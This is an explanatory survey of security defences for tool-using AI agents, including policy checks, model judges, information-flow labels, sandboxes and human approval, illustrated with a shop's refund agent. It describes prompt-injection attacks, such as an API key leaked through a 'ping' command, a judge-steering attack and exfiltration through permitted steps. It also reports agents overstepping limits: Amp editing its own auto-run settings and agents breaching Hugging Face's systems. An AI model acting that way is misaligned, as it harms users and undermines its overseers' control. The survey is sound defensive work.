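On AgentDojo with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov while limiting the attack success rate to 0.8%. A capable model can apparently write a good policy for a fairly predictable task. These results could also change a lot depending on who answers Progent's requests for extra permissions.

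The delays these checks add are hard to compare. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-Max, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 seconds to 10.3, while CaMeL, the defence that isolates untrusted text, took 81.7. Each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds, but that covers only the checking software, not the whole task. Zhang and colleagues report no timings for ActGov, but it is probably much slower than AgentCap's checks because it uses a language model to establish some of its facts.

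None of these tests involved an attacker who could read the policy and keep adjusting the attack. Such an attacker would presumably look for arguments that the policy doesn't restrict. Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy left an argument unrestricted or hadn't labeled the field that carried the attacker's value. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

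ToolFence, AgentCap and ActGov also trust the user's request, which would be a mistake in the shop's customer chat. If a dishonest customer asks for $400 on her own order, a policy compiled from her request would authorise it. In one of ToolFence's own tests, its full checks let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, presented as a new landlord's. The shop should therefore apply its own policy to every call first and use a task policy only to further restrict the calls its own policy allows.

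### A language model as the judge

The shop's policy compares facts a program can look up, so it can't assess whether a customer's story about a broken pan makes sense, or whether "send back what I'm owed" refers to the pan or the whole set. A second language model could read the conversation and check whether the proposed refund fits it.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system of this kind for airline, retail and telecoms agents. Ordinary code keeps a record of each request, and a *verifier* model reads this record along with the company's written policy, the tool specifications and the conversation so far. The verifier runs before the agent answers each message, and again when the agent proposes a change that the current stage of the work doesn't permit. Because it follows the whole conversation, it can guide the agent towards a missing step instead of only rejecting a call.

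The verifier uses the same model as the agent. That may be convenient, but a story that convinces one could well convince the other.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) directly compared a model's decisions with those of fixed rules. It implemented one policy as logic rules, as ordinary code with scores and conditions, and as instructions to the open model gpt-oss-120b. All three versions received the same structured facts about the tools and the task, and all three made the right decision in each of 20 test scenarios.

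Ravindran and Deochake point out that the catalogue of scenarios was small and "co-designed with the policy rules". The score of 20 out of 20 shows that each version correctly implements the policy its designers had in mind, but it is weak evidence of how well ToolGuardian handles cases they didn't foresee. Ravindran and Deochake didn't measure how often attacks would succeed without ToolGuardian or how many tasks agents completed with it, so its results can't go in the table above.

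With the explicit rules removed from its prompt, the model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right, wrongly blocking four and wrongly allowing one. With the rules about combinations of calls removed, the ordinary code got 16 right and wrongly allowed four workflows. One workflow of this type reads database records and then updates a GitHub project. Either call may be fine alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service. For these scenarios, at least, which rules the policy contained mattered more than whether a model or a program applied them.

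The model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision, while the logic solver used negligible compute. Most of the effort with logic rules went into writing and testing them.

The main risk in judging tool calls is that a judge that reads the agent's conversation also reads whatever an attacker has put there. Ravindran and Deochake's model did not face this risk because they gave it tidy facts. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack called JudgeDeceiver, which automatically generates text to steer a judge towards the attacker's preferred verdict. The attack targets judges that choose between written answers, but a judge of tool calls has the same weakness if it reads text from outsiders.

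Developers can limit what a judge reads, but this makes its decisions somewhat less reliable. *ScopeJudge* (2026) examines this trade-off for agents that carry out security testing. A judge that receives only the policy and the proposed call uses the fewest tokens and reads almost nothing an attacker wrote. The full transcript gives it more information but includes every tool result. Summarising those results is a compromise. ScopeJudge treats the user's message as safe because the operator writes it. In the shop's chat, a customer writes that message and may be trying to cheat the shop.

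Li and colleagues tested a judge on tool calls while measuring the contribution of each part of ToolFence. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent on Agent Security Bench:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
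| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without reviewed additions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The judge stopped nearly as many attacks as ToolFence did, though it took twice as long. This is fairly good evidence for judges, but the attacks aimed to mislead the agent, not the judge, and an attacker who knew about the judge might do better. Attack success almost quintupled without the argument checks (fourth row).

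The last row is a reason to use a model somewhere in the process. When ToolFence couldn't add permissions during a task, the agent completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence. But a model can also add the wrong permissions, and Li and colleagues attribute some of the successful attacks on AgentLAB to this. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may approve it.

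The shop can use a judge more safely by letting it refer a refund request to staff but never letting it approve one that the fixed rules would deny. A customer who fools the judge then gets only what those rules allow. An honest customer whose story the judge doubts has to wait for staff to read it.

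## What checks on tool calls fail to stop

The shop's policy adds up the refunds within each order but not across orders. A customer who has placed twenty orders can ask for $40 back on each, and the runtime will allow all twenty calls and pay her $800. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in agent authorisation.

This gap is easy to close. The shop can keep a second total for each account and send refund requests to staff once that total passes, say, $100 in 90 days. Cheats may then open more accounts, so the shop might also count by payment card or delivery address. But running totals only help with harms that add up, and only if someone has thought of what to count.

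### Permitted steps that leak data

Tool calls can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to email that file to the auditor. A check of the email call alone would pass it, because the user permits the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is the source of the file's contents, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

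The main technical reply is *information-flow control*, in which software labels each piece of data and checks the labels before a call runs. AgentCap and ToolFence check where single arguments came from, while information-flow control also passes labels on to everything the agent derives from the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. When a model writes text z from inputs x and y, the software combines their labels cautiously:

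- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the shop gives the managers' agent an email tool. Anyone may read the returns page, but only managers may read the customer list, so only managers may read a summary that draws on both. The gift note is untrusted because a customer wrote it. Anything the model writes after reading the note is also untrusted.

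Kolluri and colleagues apply two rules to these labels. A call with consequences, such as a refund, may run only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends data out may run if trusted data led to it or if every recipient may read the data. If the gift note makes the agent email the customer list to a stranger, the second rule blocks the call because the note is untrusted and the stranger may not read the list. The rule also blocks the email to the auditor, because the supplier's note led to it and the auditor may not read the raw rows.

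### How CaMeL and SPA apply the labels

In an ordinary agent, these rules would block a lot of legitimate work. Once the model has read one gift note, the rules treat all its later output as untrusted, including the refund the manager asked for.

CaMeL, the 2025 defence that isolates untrusted text, avoids this by using two models. As Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain, one model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the data that the program handles. The other reads untrusted text but can't change the program. For a manager who wants to refund $8 on order K-20417, the program might be:

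```
order = find_order("K-20417")
issue_refund(order.id, 8.00)
```

The gift note is in `order`, but the model that wrote the program never reads the note, so the note can't add a third line to the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks each tool's policy before running the tool. If the manager had asked for a refund of whatever amount the note mentions, the second model would extract that amount, and a policy for `issue_refund` could block the refund because a customer wrote the amount.

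SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It follows the labels through every step and branch, and rejects the plan if it would disclose restricted data or let untrusted data drive a sensitive action. It also keeps labels on stored results. In one example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. The planning model receives a description of what was stored but not its contents. The account number is still labeled untrusted, so SPA can reject the payment.

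Under the same rule, SPA could reject payment of a genuine invoice, because its account number also comes from outside. Such rejections are the main reason SPA completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The 53.0% and 62.5% figures already include the effect of SPA's restrictive planning, so the loss compared with an ordinary agent may be larger.

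The *AttriGuard* tests found a drop from 58% to 38% for CaMeL. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, a system that lets a model keep using tools after reading untrusted data, but with only as much privilege as the source of that data. With both systems' policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL, but there are only 21 such tasks and ELBA's developers ran the comparison. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require weaker protection.

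### Labels that spread too far or miss a leak

When a model combines several inputs, nobody can reliably tell which of them shaped its answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that software must currently assume they all did. Restrictive labels therefore spread until they block much of the system's work, a problem known as *label creep*.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread in groups of agents that pass work to one another. Labels spread less when agents had more direct links, when there were more agents, and when only a few agents held the sensitive tools, but none of these designs stopped the spread. They conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation counted tool calls that ran with a sensitive label, which is only a rough guide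 to how many tasks a real agent would fail.

*Sightline* (2026) proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that flowed into the result. In its tests, this removed more label creep than other methods, and a policy using the reduced labels blocked all 34 attack calls. This is promising, but with so few calls, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8%.

Labels can also miss a leak when the data sent out looks harmless. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if her Monday appointment is a confidential job interview and Wednesday if it is an ordinary meeting. The choice of day reveals something about the appointment, even though each message contains only a free time.

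Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor looking at one run at a time can't catch a leak of the private reason without raising false alarms, because any single run could have come from an assistant that ignores that reason. The remedy is to compare runs in which only the private reason differs. One comparison isn't enough to prove a leak, since models' answers vary randomly.

Other failures that come from combining actions are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs with a live agent, Pandey and colleagues found that individually permitted disclosures together revealed more than the user had agreed to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combined disclosures eliminated the failure.

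### Wrong policies

The runtime enforces a policy as written, including any mistakes in it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how often a language model leaves out conditions when it writes a policy directly from a description. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, and the status condition in 44% of the policies that needed one. In the shop, leaving out the ownership condition would turn "customers may refund their own orders" into "customers may refund orders".

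A syntax checker won't catch a policy that lets anyone refund anything, because the policy is syntactically valid. *Reparo* (2026) used such a checker to repair policies written by models, and 99% to 100% of the results were valid, but that is little evidence that they were correct. People also make mistakes when writing policies, and *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) finds that even simple handwritten ones are hard to verify.

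Checking each rule's meaning against the sentence it came from helps. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used a model for this check, and the model caught 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors. The model can't judge a rule that was never extracted, so the researchers added fixed checks for missing rules. The shop has only eleven rules, so it can also test its policy directly, for instance by signing in as one customer and trying to refund another's order.

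### Tasks nobody can specify in advance

The shop knows roughly what its customers will ask for, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, argues that one fixed rule can be both too strict and too lenient. Its example is CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill she received by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the email. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't restrict the amount, so a malicious web page could inflate the price.

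Writing a new policy for each task doesn't fully solve this. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing can't list in advance the files the agent will need, because the first error log determines where to look next. The agent has to change its plan, and perhaps its permissions, after reading text that an attacker may have written.

Xiang and colleagues suggest letting a model judge such changes, but showing it only a structured summary of the proposed change, never the raw text. When it is unclear what the user wants, such as which emails count as urgent, they would have the system ask her.

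This makes a model part of the *trusted computing base*, the components that the system's security depends on. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a workshop report on AI agent security, point out that a check which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. They call building provable defences on such a component "challenging—perhaps impossible".

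Xiang and colleagues accept that their design can't guarantee security, and they aim to make low-effort attacks fail. That seems a sensible goal for a general assistant, whose users would otherwise have to do the work themselves. The shop can instead rely on ordinary code to enforce its refund limit.

### People who approve too much

Systems often send doubtful calls to a person. Hossain and colleagues tested how well this works with 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers used one of four approval screens:

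| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

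Showing people more information seems to help a good deal, though it takes them longer. The benefit of the last screen over the plain log is uncertain, since the adjusted difference could range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The study doesn't measure fatigue, because each session lasted only about 20 minutes. It may also overstate how careful people are at work, because half the requests were unsafe, whereas a shop employee might approve hundreds of honest refunds before a bad one arrives.

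One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests in the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every call with consequences needed about 48 approvals. Asking only when a call broke the label rules reduced this to 32, and hiding untrusted text from the planning model, as Microsoft's system FIDES does, reduced it to 19. The share of tasks completed stayed about the same.

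Kolluri and colleagues also let a user approve a piece of data instead of each call based on it. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, she reads and approves it once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This saves effort, but if she misses a malicious instruction, her approval still allows every later call based on the email.

They report that no attack succeeds, but this assumes that a person stops every malicious call that reaches her. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped far fewer. A better design blocks the calls that software can identify as forbidden and asks people only about the rest. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block calls automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

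### One name for many actions

The refund tool does one thing, so a few rules about its arguments cover most of what can go wrong. A shell is also a single tool, but it runs whatever command it receives, and that command can be an entire program, so a rule that permits the shell puts almost no limit on what the agent may do.

Rules about the text of commands can't cover every way to express the same action. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a fault in March 2026 in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checked only the first part of a chained command against its list of forbidden commands. An agent that can run Python can also open a forbidden file without using any forbidden shell command. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks calls against formally stated rules, stops calls whose effect it can't model, such as general shell commands. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped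 on one benchmark.

Even a harmless-looking command can leak data. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on Claude Code. The agent needed approval to run many network commands but not `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read an API key and include it in the address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address on the internet sent the key to the attacker's server.

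A *sandbox* limits what a program can reach. The operating system can refuse to open the file that holds the key, and a network filter can block connections and address lookups outside an approved list. These controls act on the file access or the connection, so they don't depend on recognising every command that might cause it. The agent must not be able to change them. In another of Christodorescu and colleagues' cases, the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file and add commands to the list it ran automatically.

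Browsers have a similar problem, because a click may open a menu or place an order, so a rule about clicks would be almost useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, since a request to place an order looks the same however the agent triggered it.

A sandbox can't replace permissions on tools. If an agent needs a key to upload software to one server, the sandbox has to let it use the key and reach the server, and can't check whether the agent is uploading the right software. Isolation can also fail. Gregory and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The kitchenware shop can avoid most of these problems by not giving its agent a shell or a browser.

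### Tests that flatter defences

Much of the evidence for checks on tool calls comes from the AgentDojo benchmark. Xiang and colleagues cite a finding that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions. A defence that fixes the plan at the start therefore loses few points, but might be useless for debugging. The benchmark's attacks are also easier to stop than real ones. Most try to trigger a tool call very different from the one the user wanted, whereas a real attacker might change $100 to $1,000 in the same call. The wording of the benchmark's attacks is also fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that many defences do badly once an attacker can adapt.

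The standard attacks are even less informative with newer models. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, all four models resisted every one of the 105 Slack attacks with no policies in force, so there were no successful attacks for a defence to prevent. The researchers then changed the software so that any sub-agent that read an injected instruction received it as its task. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model, but with policies none succeeded in 735 runs on each model. The agents again completed fewer tasks with policies in force, with Claude Opus 4.7 finishing 351 of 735 instead of 523.

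This is a better test than the usual one, because the result doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled. But it doesn't include an attacker who studies the policy and looks for something it allows.

Benchmarks can also make defences look worse than they are. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the usual comparison counts a task as failed if the defended agent would need a person's approval, but lets the undefended agent do anything without asking. Few companies would let an agent send money without approval. When both agents had to get approval for risky calls, FIDES raised the share of tasks that o3-mini completed unaided from 24.3% without label checks to 50.1%.

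### Whether a published policy helps attackers

A customer who reads the shop's policy would notice that its refund limit applies to each order separately. She could also find this out by asking for small refunds on two orders, so publishing the policy saves her little effort. Publishing it would help her more with a gap that can only be exploited through an unusual sequence of tool calls.

Pandey and colleagues built AL-SYNTH, a program that searches for such sequences. Given a list of tools, a policy and a description of what the monitor can observe, it returns a shortest example of permitted behaviour that breaks a broader rule, such as a limit on what the user agreed to share. An attacker could run a program like this on the shop's published texts, but the shop could run it before publishing them. AL-SYNTH also identifies what the monitor would need to observe to catch the problem, which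 is more useful to the shop than to the attacker.

Public review could also catch simpler mistakes, such as a missing ownership condition, which is obvious to an experienced reader. A policy that many companies copy may attract readers who report such mistakes. A small shop's policy is more likely to interest cheats than unpaid experts, so the shop might gain more by paying someone to review it before publication. Both public and paid reviewers need the policy that the runtime enforces as well as the system prompt.

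Hiding the policy from users may require hiding it from the agent too. Kolluri and colleagues wrote each tool's security rules into its description so that the model could take them into account when planning. Together with other changes, this raised the share of tasks that o3-mini completed without approval from 50.1% to 59.1%. A shop that wants the same benefit has to put its rules in the tool specifications, where customers may be able to extract them.
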